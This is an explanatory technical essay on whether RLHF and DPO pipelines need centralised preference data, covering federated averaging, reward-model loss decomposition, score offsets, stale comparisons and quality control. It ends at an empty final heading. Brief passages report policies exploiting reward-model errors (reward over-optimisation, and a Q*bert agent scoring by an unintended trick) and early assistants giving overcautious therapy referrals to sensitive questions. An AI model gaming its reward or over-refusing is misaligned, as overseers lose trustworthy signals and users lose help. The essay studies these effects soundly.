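# Learning from human rankings without pooling the data: why RLHF pipelines assume centralised preferences, and what happens when the data stay distributed

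## How does a system learn from human rankings, and what is federated training?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks where people can judge success but can't write a formula for it. For example, most people can read two answers to the same question and pick the more helpful one. Usually, a developer gathers many such judgements into one dataset, fits a model that predicts them, and trains the system to produce output that this model scores highly.

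Federated learning trains one shared model on data that stay where they arose. Each participant, called a client, may be a phone, hospital or firm. It trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the changed parameters to a server, which combines them with those from other clients. Federated learning and RLHF developed separately, and RLHF as most developers practise it assumes a central store of everybody's data, which federated learning tries to avoid. Whether the two methods fit together depends on what the RLHF pipeline computes from a human judgement and how averaging affects models that different clients have trained.

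### Ratings, comparisons and rankings

A rating scores one output on its own, such as four out of five, "bad" or "good", or a thumbs up. A comparison, or preference pair, records that a person preferred one response to another for the same prompt. In robotics and games, the two items compared are trajectories, which are recordings of what an agent did from a starting state onwards. A full ranking puts several outputs in order and contains a comparison for every pair, so a ranking of four responses contains six comparisons.

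Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that common practice is to train on relative judgements and keep ratings as supporting information. A labeller may enter a single number on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The number looks like a rating, but it compares the two responses. Anthropic's early work used a similar scale with eight points and no option for a tie, then reduced each answer to "A" or "B" before fitting any model, which discarded the strength of the preference. Lambert also points out that the preferred response can be incorrect, as long as it is better than the other one.

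*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) makes a case against comparisons on the grounds that each one carries a single bit of information. A person who sees two poor outputs can at best call them equal, and cannot record that both are poor. Ratings carry more information, but people may use the scale differently, so one person's "three" may be another's "four". In the paper's study, eight people could choose how many rating classes to use, and the number ranged from 4 to 12. Comparisons avoid this problem because the same person judges both items, so any personal leniency applies to both.

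### From choices to scores

To train on comparisons a developer needs a rule that connects choices to numbers. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends on the two rewards like this:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

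If the rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. A gap of 1.10 in A's favour raises it to 75% (odds of three to one), and a gap of 2.20 raises it to 90% (nine to one). The model therefore predicts that people will be inconsistent, and the more often they choose the same response, the larger the estimated gap.

Only the difference between the two rewards affects the predicted probabilities, so adding 5 to both rewards does not change them. More generally, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding or subtracting any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted choice the same. Comparisons therefore cannot determine a reward's absolute level. Two models can predict the same preferences and still give the same response quite different scores, which matters when comparing scores from separately trained models.

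The Plackett–Luce model extends the rule to full rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices, starting with first place. Each response has the weight $e^{r}$. If A, B and C have weights 4, 2 and 1, A comes first with probability 4/7. B then beats C for second place with probability 2/3, leaving C third. The order A, B, C has probability 4/7 × 2/3, or about 0.38, while the reverse order has probability 1/7 × 1/3, or about 0.05. With only two responses, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

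### The three stages

For language models, Rafailov and colleagues describe the standard pipeline in three stages.

The first is supervised fine-tuning. A developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on good examples of the task, such as well-written answers. The resulting model can do the task to some extent, and it is the starting point for both networks that follow.

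In the second stage this model writes two answers to each of many prompts, people choose between them, and the developer fits a reward model $r_\phi$ to the choices. The reward model is usually the fine-tuned network with one extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Writing $y_w$ for the answer a person preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss averages over all comparisons $\mathcal{D}$:

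$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.10 higher than the other, that comparison adds −log 0.75, about 0.29, to the loss. If it scores the preferred answer 1.10 lower, the comparison adds 1.39. Training adjusts the parameters to make the second case rarer, which makes this a form of binary classification.

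The third stage is reinforcement learning. The model in training, now called the policy $\pi_\theta$, writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (typically proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big)$$

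The second term is a penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the model from the first stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy would eventually produce strange answers that score well, because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The penalty also keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

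Human comparisons enter this pipeline only in the second stage. The third stage uses prompts and the reward model's scores. In practice, developers repeat these stages because, as Lambert explains, comparisons work best when the answers come from the current family of models. As the policy changes, so do its answers, and old comparisons describe text it no longer produces. Meta collected data for its Llama 2 models in 14 rounds.

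### Ranked trajectories and rated trajectories

The same two steps, from rankings to a reward and from the reward to a policy, also work outside language. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduces T-REX, a method that applies them to recordings of an agent playing a game or moving a simulated robot. Earlier methods for learning from behaviour inferred a reward under which the demonstrator appeared close to perfect, so they rarely produced an agent better than the demonstrator. T-REX instead infers a reward that explains why some demonstrations rank above others.

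In the first step, a network assigns a reward to each state. The rewards along a trajectory add up to its total, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two totals into a predicted preference. The loss is the one from the second stage above, with trajectory totals in place of answer scores. Twelve ranked Atari recordings give only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut the recordings into 6,000 pairs of short clips and labelled each clip by the rank of its recording. Many of those labels are wrong, because a good player has bad moments, but there are plenty of them. Only the second step needs access to the game. In that step, PPO trains a policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames of play, with no reference policy to constrain it.

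The policy beat the best demonstration in seven of eight Atari games. It averaged 221 points in Breakout, against 32 for the best demonstration, and reached 32,346 in Q\*bert, against 800. In the eighth game, Hero, it scored zero against a best demonstration of 13,235, which the authors attribute to a reward that extrapolated badly in a more complex game. The policy succeeded in Q\*bert even though the learned reward tracked the true score poorly. It used a repeatable trick that no demonstration contained, luring an enemy off the edge.

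The rankings in those experiments came from the game's own score. Brown and colleagues also paid online workers to compare the recordings. The majority labels agreed with the true order in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games. In a separate test on a simulated hopping robot, T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs. There is therefore good evidence that the method tolerates some noise, at least when the errors are random.

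*TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) later reused T-REX's reward step but replaced live play with training on a fixed set of recordings. On most simulated robot tasks, it reports scores that match or exceed those from training on the true reward. The comparison is less convincing because the rankings again came from known scores, and the headline figure for each robot task equals the best of four runs that ranked different shares of the data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a ranking estimator of this type can keep a constant error in the reward it recovers, even on datasets from which another method can recover the reward almost exactly. The proof uses specially constructed cases, so it does not show how often this happens. Another objection in the paper is that ranking needs strict preferences,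 which two demonstrators who are equally good at different tasks do not supply.

Rating-based methods start from scores on single trajectories. One example, R4 by Kharyal and colleagues, is close to learning from rankings because it uses only the order of the ratings. At each training step, R4 draws one trajectory from each rating class, predicts a total reward for each, and ranks the totals with a smoothed, differentiable sorting function. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted ranks and the human ratings. Suppose a person puts three trajectories in classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The squared errors are 1, 0 and 1, so the loss is 2/3.

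In simulation, R4 learned faster than every rival in three of six robot tasks, with the same number of labels for each method. Three of the rivals learn from comparisons between two trajectories, so the simulated judge had to view twice as many trajectories per label for those methods. With eight human participants, who gave 100 ratings per task, R4 beat an earlier rating method in both tasks. No group in that study gave comparisons, so it doesn't show which kind of feedback suits people better. It does show that ratings from people with very different habits remain usable when the algorithm uses only the order of the ratings and fits a separate reward model to each person, as Kharyal and colleagues did.

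### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning is laborious, because several large networks must stay in memory and the policy must generate new text throughout. Rafailov and colleagues used algebra to show that a policy can be trained on the penalised objective above directly from the rankings, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. They called this method direct preference optimisation (DPO).

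Take one prompt and write the divergence out. Maximising the objective is then the same as minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\Big]$$

Now define a new distribution, which is the reference policy with each answer reweighted by its reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. With this definition, the quantity to minimise becomes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

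Lowering β makes the best policy favour higher-reward answers more strongly. Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to two answers, and the first has a reward 1.10 higher. With β = 1, the best policy produces the first answer 75% of the time. With β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues used, the odds in favour of the first answer are $e^{11}$, about 60,000 to one.

Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ for a language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logarithms gives the reward in terms of the policy:

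$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss, with the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$, yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\Big)\Big]$$

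Each comparison now trains the policy directly. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, more strongly when the policy currently ranks the pair in the wrong order. The reward model is now implicit in the policy, with the log-ratio serving as the reward.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summarising forum posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of cases. These margins are modest and the models small, but DPO is relevant to distributed data because it replaces reinforcement learning with an ordinary average of losses over comparisons, which clients can compute on their own records in federated DPO.

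### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced federated learning with phones in mind, because they hold typed messages and photographs that are useful for training but private. Its algorithm, FedAvg, works for any objective that averages a loss over individual examples. The reward-model and DPO losses both qualify, with each comparison counted as one example. One round goes as follows.

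1. The server holds the current parameters $w_t$. It picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them a copy.
2. Each chosen client splits its own data into small batches and takes gradient steps on them, passing over the whole local dataset one or more times.
3. The client sends its new parameters to the server. The data stay put.
4. The server averages the parameters it receives, weighting each client by its number of examples, and the average becomes $w_{t+1}$.

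Suppose three clients with 100, 300 and 600 comparisons return values of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for one parameter. The parameter's new value is 0.1 × 2.0 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The same calculation applies to every parameter in the model.

When every client takes part and takes one gradient step on all its data, the weighted average equals the step that a central computer would take on the pooled dataset. The equality fails once clients take several steps, because after the first step each client computes its gradients at different parameter values. McMahan and colleagues accepted this mismatch to reduce communication, which they expected to be the bottleneck, and they reported needing 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds than with one step at a time.

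McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of two neural networks gives a useful network. They used two small networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was much worse than either network when the two started from different random values, but it did better than both on the full training set when they started from the same values. FedAvg therefore begins every round from one shared set of parameters. However, the two sets of images were random samples from the same collection, which is the easy case.

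For a language model, the size of the message is also a problem. A model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 14 gigabytes. McMahan and colleagues assumed that phones upload at one megabyte per second at most, and at that speed a client would need nearly four hours to send one update. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes the update smaller. The client freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to $W$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 65,536, which is 1/256 as many. An update reduced by that ratio would upload in about a minute. LoRA does create a small problem for federated training, because averaging the $B$s and the $A$s separately is not the same as averaging their products. For example, if the matrices were single numbers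 and two clients held 1 × 1 and 3 × 3, the average of the products would be 5, but the product of the averages would be 2 × 2 = 4.

### Averaging without a server

McMahan and colleagues called their data "decentralized", but their method still uses a server to coordinate training. Decentralised training in the stricter sense has no server, and clients in a network exchange parameters only with their neighbours. *Decentralized Federated Averaging* (2021) adapts FedAvg to this setting. In each round, a client trains on its own data, sends its parameters to its neighbours, and then updates its parameters to an average of its own and those it received.

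Repeated local averaging spreads information through the whole network. Suppose four clients in a ring hold the values 8, 0, 0 and 0 for one parameter, so the mean is 2. If each client averages its value with those of its two neighbours, the values after one exchange are 2.67, 2.67, 0 and 2.67. After three exchanges they are 2.07, 2.07, 1.78 and 2.07, all close to the mean, although no client exchanged values directly with the one opposite. In real training the clients also keep learning between exchanges, which makes their values diverge again. In a large network with few links, averaging takes longer to bring the values back together.

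### When clients' data differ

Most machine learning assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same source. Shuffling a central dataset and dividing it among clients would preserve this, and each client's loss would be an unbiased but noisy estimate of the loss on all the data. But real clients each collect their own data, and McMahan and colleagues acknowledge that a client's loss may then be an arbitrarily bad estimate of the overall loss.

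Clients' data can differ in several ways. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025) gives the example of two identical security cameras that watch gardens in different countries. The objects in view differ, and if one country has no cacti, its camera never records the label "cactus". *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) adds that clients may hold different amounts of data or label the same inputs differently.

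In preference data, the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label records which response was preferred. A hospital and a software firm will have different prompts, and one may hold fifty comparisons while the other holds fifty thousand. But if the software shuffles the order of the two responses, the labels "first" and "second" will each turn up about half the time on every client, whatever its users prefer. Experiments with federated image classifiers have often made clients differ by giving some mostly one class of picture and others mostly another. Realistic experiments on preference learning instead have to vary the prompts, the amount of data or the preferences themselves. Differences in preferences are the hardest for averaging to handle, since two clients may hold identical prompts and responses with opposite labels, and collecting more comparisons from either will not bring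 them closer.

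## Where does the pipeline need all the preference data in one place?

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, writes that ranking-based reinforcement learning and RLHF pipelines assume central access to the data and are difficult to extend to federated or serverless settings. Jiang makes this claim in the introduction to motivate distributing DPO instead, and supports it with three citations but no argument. Judging by its title, one of the cited papers is about ratings, not rankings. Another is a survey of reward models. The third, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant on comparisons it had collected itself. This shows only what one developer did, and a developer who already holds all the data has little reason to test whether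 the method would work if the data were distributed.

Jiang, Liu and Sarkar (2026), in *Vision Paper*, call this idea the "Centralization Assumption" and extend it to DPO and related methods, which they say also assume that the comparisons and the reference policy are accessible everywhere. But they also write the DPO objective as a weighted sum of client losses, which clients can minimise without pooling their data. It therefore helps to distinguish mathematical from practical dependence on centralised data. A dependence is mathematical if separating the data changes the answer or makes it impossible to compute. It is practical if the computation still works but the developer loses something useful, such as the ability to read the data.

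Only the reward model is trained directly on preferences, so any mathematical need to pool them has to come from that stage. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations, the reward model used 33,000 prompts with ranked responses, and the reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

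### The reward loss is a sum over comparisons

Suppose client $k$ holds $n_k$ of the $n$ comparisons, and $\mathcal{L}_k$ is the average loss on its own records. The reward-model loss on the pooled data is then

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\mathcal{L}_k(\phi), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_k(\phi)$$

No term in the loss combines records from two clients, so averaging the gradients before every step reproduces central training exactly. FedBis, a federated method for learning a preference model, builds on this property. The two responses in a comparison must be kept together because the loss depends on the difference between their scores, but the client that recorded the comparison already has both. Jiang calls the DPO objective "non-additive", which is true only in the narrow sense that the loss for a comparison can't be split between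 its two responses.

Suppose two clients have each compared the same responses, A and B, 100 times. Client 1 preferred A in 90 cases and client 2 in 30. The only unknown is the reward gap $d$ between A and B, and the slope of a client's average loss is $\sigma(d)-p$, where $p$ is the share of its choices that went to A. At $d=0$ the clients' slopes are −0.4 and +0.2, which average −0.1. The pooled data contain 120 choices of A out of 200, so the pooled slope is 0.5 − 0.6, also −0.1. Averaging the clients' slopes matches pooling their data at every later step too, and both procedures finish at a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

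If each client instead fits its own model fully before the models are averaged, client 1 arrives at log(0.9/0.1), which is 2.20, and client 2 at log(0.3/0.7), which is −0.85. The average is 0.68. A model with that gap predicts that people choose A 66% of the time, but they chose it 60% of the time. The logarithm stretches probabilities near 0 and 1, so the client with the more lopsided preference shifts the average more than it would shift the pooled vote share. More data would not remove the error. With 100,000 comparisons per client at the same rates, the gap that matches the 60% rate would still be 0.41, and the average would still be 0.68.

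FedAvg, with its several local steps per round, lies between these two procedures. For the same two clients, with a step size of 1 and rounds repeated until the shared value settles, the arithmetic gives:

| Local steps per round | Final reward gap | Predicted share choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 61% |
| 20 | 0.61 | 65% |
| Until each local fit is complete | 0.68 | 66% |

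If both clients had chosen A 60% of the time, every row would be 0.41, so the error requires both local training and disagreement between the clients.

Averaging at every step is therefore always possible in principle, but the main objection is the time spent uploading. One pass over 44,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes about 690 steps. At the upload speed McMahan and colleagues assumed for phones, sending all the gradients of a 7-billion-parameter model 690 times would take around 110 days in total. Sending LoRA updates 1/256 of the size would take about 10 hours.

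The order of operations also matters. The Google DeepMind pipeline in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) sums the reward model's gradients over a batch, clips the total to limit its size, and passes it to AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each step using past gradients. Clipping before adding can give a different result. If two clients have gradients of 3 and −1 and the limit is 1, a server that adds first gets 2 and clips it to 1. If the clients clip first, the server receives 1 and −1, which add to 0. A federated system reproduces central training only if the server clips and rescales after combining the gradients.

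InstructGPT's method of batching comparisons requires only that each labeller's ranking stay in one piece, which it does when each client keeps its own data. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 comparisons. When the InstructGPT team shuffled these into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because comparisons that share a prompt are highly correlated. The team solved the problem by putting all the comparisons from a prompt into the same batch element.

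Lambert points out that, without reweighting, prompts with more responses contribute more to the loss because they generate more pairs. FedAvg's usual weighting by number of examples would cause the same problem between clients if each pair counted as an example. A client that ranks nine responses per prompt would get six times the weight of one that ranks four, for the same number of prompts. Weighting clients by prompts instead of pairs avoids this.

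### Some rankings exist only in the joint data

The Bradley–Terry model can place two responses on a common scale only if a chain of comparisons connects them. Suppose client 1 prefers A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and client 2 prefers B to C in 75 of 100. Each gap is 1.10 in log-odds, so A leads C by 2.20, and the model predicts that people would choose A over C 90% of the time. Neither client could have worked this out alone, because client 1 has never seen C and client 2 has never seen A.

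This dependence is mathematical, but it is on the combined information, not on where the records are stored. Averaging gradients at every step recovers both gaps, and therefore the ranking of A against C, while the records stay apart. Averaging finished models does much worse. If all rewards start at zero, client 1 ends with 0.55 for A, −0.55 for B and 0 for C, and client 2 ends with 0 for A, 0.55 for B and −0.55 for C. The averages are 0.275, 0 and −0.275. They have the right order, but the gap between A and C has shrunk from 2.20 to 0.55, and the predicted preference from 90% to 63%, because each client's estimates are averaged with those of a client that has no data on the same comparison.

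A client also can't fit a finite gap between the scores of A and B if it chose A in every comparison, because a larger gap always makes those choices more probable. This often happens to clients with little data. Where people in general split 60 to 40, a client with three comparisons of the pair has a 28% chance of holding unanimous labels. In practice developers stop training early or penalise large scores. Either would keep the local fit finite, but the fitted gap would then depend more on the stopping rule or penalty than on the preferences.

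In language reward modelling, the graph of comparisons is in pieces even when one company holds all of it, because a typical prompt has its own responses and hardly any response appears under two prompts. The network connects the pieces because it uses the same parameters for every prompt and can learn, say, that people like accurate answers and dislike long ones. Averaging can then dilute the weights on features in the same way. If the responses compared by client 1 differ only in accuracy and those compared by client 2 differ only in length, a simple model that adds up the two features would learn one weight from each client, and averaging the finished models would halve both.

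### Scores from different clients have no common zero

Comparisons don't determine a reward's absolute level, so developers who hold a single reward model set the zero themselves. Before reinforcement learning began, the InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. Bai and colleagues added an offset to each of their reward models, which they call preference models, so that all had the same mean on the test data when compared. A federation that trains one shared reward model can do the same, because each client can compute its local average and send only that.

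Scores are easier to misuse when the models are trained separately. Suppose client 1's model scores responses A and B at 7.20 and 5.00, and client 2's model scores them at 0.15 and 1.00. The gaps are still 2.20 and −0.85. If both models score both responses, the offsets cancel and the averages differ by 0.68, as before. But if only client 1 is online to score A and only client 2 is online to score B, A appears to lead by 6.20. Almost all of that lead comes from the arbitrary offset between the models. The offset also distorts the result if a developer applies one threshold to every client's scores or picks the highest score across models.

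One remedy is to have every model score the same reference response to each prompt and subtract that score from its other scores for that prompt. This requires sharing the prompts and reference responses, but not the preference data.

The scale, by contrast, reflects how consistently people chose. If a server rescaled every client's gaps to the same size, it would turn 2.20 and −0.85 into +1 and −1 and report a tie, even though people preferred one response 60 to 40. Rescaling gives clients with weak preferences the same weight as clients with strong ones. Someone might want that for fairness, but it is a choice about whose preferences count and should not be treated as a technical detail.

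### Comparisons go out of date

Developers keep collecting comparisons because training shifts the policy's responses away from those that people have already judged. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), the reward model can then become poorly calibrated at high rewards, because it was trained on the initial model's outputs, which mostly receive low rewards.

In the classic example, from 2022, Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, mixed the new comparisons with the old and retrained everything. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. To test whether the benefit came only from having more data, they trained two policies with identical settings on about 44,000 comparisons each. One set used responses only from the initial model. The other drew equally on the initial model, a version that picked the best of several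 samples, and the weekly policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that the source of the responses matters independently of the amount of data, although it comes from one pair of training runs.

*Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook describing practice as of 2026, reports that vendors still deliver comparisons in weekly batches, typically over six weeks for a smaller contract of about $500,000. Teams hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. Research has moved towards much faster updates. Asghari and colleagues compared gathering all comparisons from the initial policy, refreshing the policy every 400 batches, and updating both the reward model and the policy after every batch of 64 choices. The fastest schedule, combined with a method for choosing informative response pairs, needed fewer than 20,000 choices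 to match the initial-policy approach with 200,000.

The tenfold saving should be discounted somewhat, because a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro stood in for the human judges, the policy was a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the saving reflects several improvements at once. The paper also mentions a thousandfold saving, but that is an extrapolation to a million choices.

None of this requires storing the preference data centrally, but the current policy has to reach the people who compare its outputs. Users who already have the model on their devices could supply fresh comparisons during ordinary use. The difficulty is updating their copies fast enough. If the policy is updated after every batch of 64 choices, 20,000 choices involve about 310 versions, and each has to reach the clients in time for the next batch. The developer could instead generate the responses centrally and send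 those out, but then the users' prompts would have to leave their devices.

Old comparisons remain useful for retraining the reward model, so the pipeline needs continued access to them. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Meta started Llama 2 with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the mixture throughout. A federation can hold such public data on its server, but it can retrain on its clients' older comparisons only while those clients are online and have not deleted them. A user who replaces a phone may therefore remove a month of preferences from the next reward model's training data.

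Differences in model size cause a further mismatch. Almost all of Bai and colleagues' comparisons came from models with 52 billion parameters. When they trained much smaller policies against the resulting reward models, they saw some instability, probably because the small models' text differed from the text the reward models were trained on. A federation that collected comparisons from small models on phones to improve a large model would have the reverse problem.

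### The policy stage needs prompts and a judge

The policy stage uses no comparisons, but it needs a reward model wherever the policy generates responses. In the fastest schedule of Asghari and colleagues, each update uses 2,048 responses (16 for each of 128 prompts), but the simulated human judges only 64 pairs, so the reward model supplies the rest of the feedback. They also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. This did better than never refreshing the data, but was not competitive with the version that used a reward model.

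A reward model is a file, so the server can keep it next to the policy or send it to the clients, depending on memory and bandwidth. Scoring is more awkward if each client refuses to share even its fitted reward model, because the server would have to send every sampled response to every client.

The pipeline also needs prompts in one place, though this is less obvious. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning prompts came from customers of OpenAI's API, and a hospital's prompts may be at least as sensitive as its preferences. Generated prompts are a partial substitute. Bai and colleagues showed a large language model about ten good human queries at a time and had it write more, adding 369,000 prompts to 137,000 from their existing data. Reinforcement learning was about as efficient on the generated prompts as on the human ones. But these prompts were everyday requests to a general assistant,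 and a model that has never seen a hospital's queries may imitate them poorly.

### Quality control without reading the data

The largest practical losses from keeping the data distributed are in the quality checks that people do by reading it. Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers accounted for about 80% of their early data. They read those workers' conversations, kept the workers who wrote well, and banned a few who supplied very poor data. They chose this over measuring agreement because it was simple. When they later measured agreement, their researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same response only about 63% of the time. The InstructGPT team instead screened its roughly 40 contractors with a test and gave them detailed instructions and a shared chat room for questions. Its training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

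Screening tests and instructions carry over to a federation of hospitals or firms, but reading the conversations does not. A server could catch people who click at random by sending every client some pairs with known answers, but poor agreement on the real data would still be ambiguous. Judged by client 1's preferences, most of client 2's labels in the example above look wrong. Client 2 might be careless or malicious, or might simply prefer B. Agreement can be as low as 63% even among people working on the same project, so the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

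Lambert adds that buyers expect to throw away a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems, and that subtle biases get into the labels, such as a preference for long or flattering answers. Length is easy to check locally, since a client can count how often it preferred the longer response and send only the count. Flattery is harder to check, because someone has to suspect it before writing a program to count it.

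Some data cleaning can be done without pooling the prompts. The InstructGPT team removed near-duplicate prompts, limited each user to 200, and filtered personal information out of the training prompts. Clients can apply the limit and the filter themselves, but finding duplicates across clients is harder because no single party sees all the prompts.

Developers can still tune a model on held-out data when the preferences stay distributed. Accuracy is an average, so each client can test the shared model on comparisons it has set aside and report only the number correct and the total. The InstructGPT team split its data by user so that nobody's prompts appeared in both the training and the test set, and a federation can do the same simply by holding out whole clients. The difficulty is that tuning takes repeated training runs. *RLHF Deciphered* describes RLHF as highly sensitive to its settings,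 and trying each new setting requires another federated training run instead of another job on a company's own machines.

Debugging falls somewhere in between. Early on, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic noticed that their policies answered any remotely sensitive question with the same exaggerated reply, often a recommendation to seek therapy. They compared the policy's scores with those of the training comparisons and found that its harmlessness scores were at the extreme end of the data, while its helpfulness scores could still improve. They traced the problem to the collection instructions for harmlessness, which had workers pick the *more* harmful response in each pair. The data therefore showed what to avoid but contained little about how to handle a difficult request well.

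Much of that investigation would be possible with distributed data, since the developer can read the policy's outputs, clients can send histograms of scores, and the instructions are not secret. It was quick because the same people wrote the instructions, held the data and trained the model. Other findings in the paper would be harder to reproduce. For example, somebody had to look at the crowdworkers' choices to notice that they often preferred responses with broken links. Jiang and colleagues concede that central training makes auditing simpler, but describe distributed safety auditing as a solvable problem. Their experiments cover reference policies and privacy noise, and do not test that claim.

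### Errors in the reward model grow under optimisation

A reward model's score is the response's true quality plus an error, so a response can score high because it is good or because the error is in its favour. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, and the harder it optimises, the more of them score high because of error. In reward over-optimisation, the score keeps rising while the quality, as judged by people, falls.

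Simple selection already shows part of the effect. Suppose a system samples 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. Assume that quality and scoring errors are independent and normally distributed, and that quality has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the chosen response scores 1.97 above average, but its quality is only 1.58 above average. With a less accurate reward model, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, the score rises to 2.50 above average while the actual improvement falls to 1.25.

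A reward model's error depends on how much data it was trained on. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time, 1,000 comparisons estimate the reward gap with a standard error of 0.06, and 100 comparisons with a standard error of 0.20. A quarter of the data doubles the error, and a tenth makes it about three times as large. Ten clients with 100 comparisons each can reach the accuracy of 1,000 by training one model jointly. If each client instead trains its own reward model and optimises a policy against it, every policy exploits errors about three times as large.

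In this example quality still improves, but by less. It would fall only if the errors grew as the policy moved away from the training data, and there is evidence that they do. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one model and used the other as a check. The two models' scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for optimisation scored the policy higher than the other did. Larger reward models were more robust than small ones. They attributed the problem to a shortage of high-scoring comparisons, which was their reason for the weekly refresh.

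Both halves were always the same size, so the experiment does not measure how much earlier the scores would diverge with less data. The argument that smaller datasets worsen over-optimisation therefore rests on the statistics above and on the same paper's finding that reward-model accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The argument is strong for clients with small datasets, but it does not establish a minimum size.

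A federation could use the same check by leaving some clients out of the joint reward model and letting them train an independent one. Bai and colleagues warn that two reward models may share the same blind spots, so their scores would agree even as quality fell. Between real clients, the scores may also diverge, either because the policy has begun to exploit errors or because the clients left out wanted something different from the start.

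## Why not simply collect the preferences centrally?

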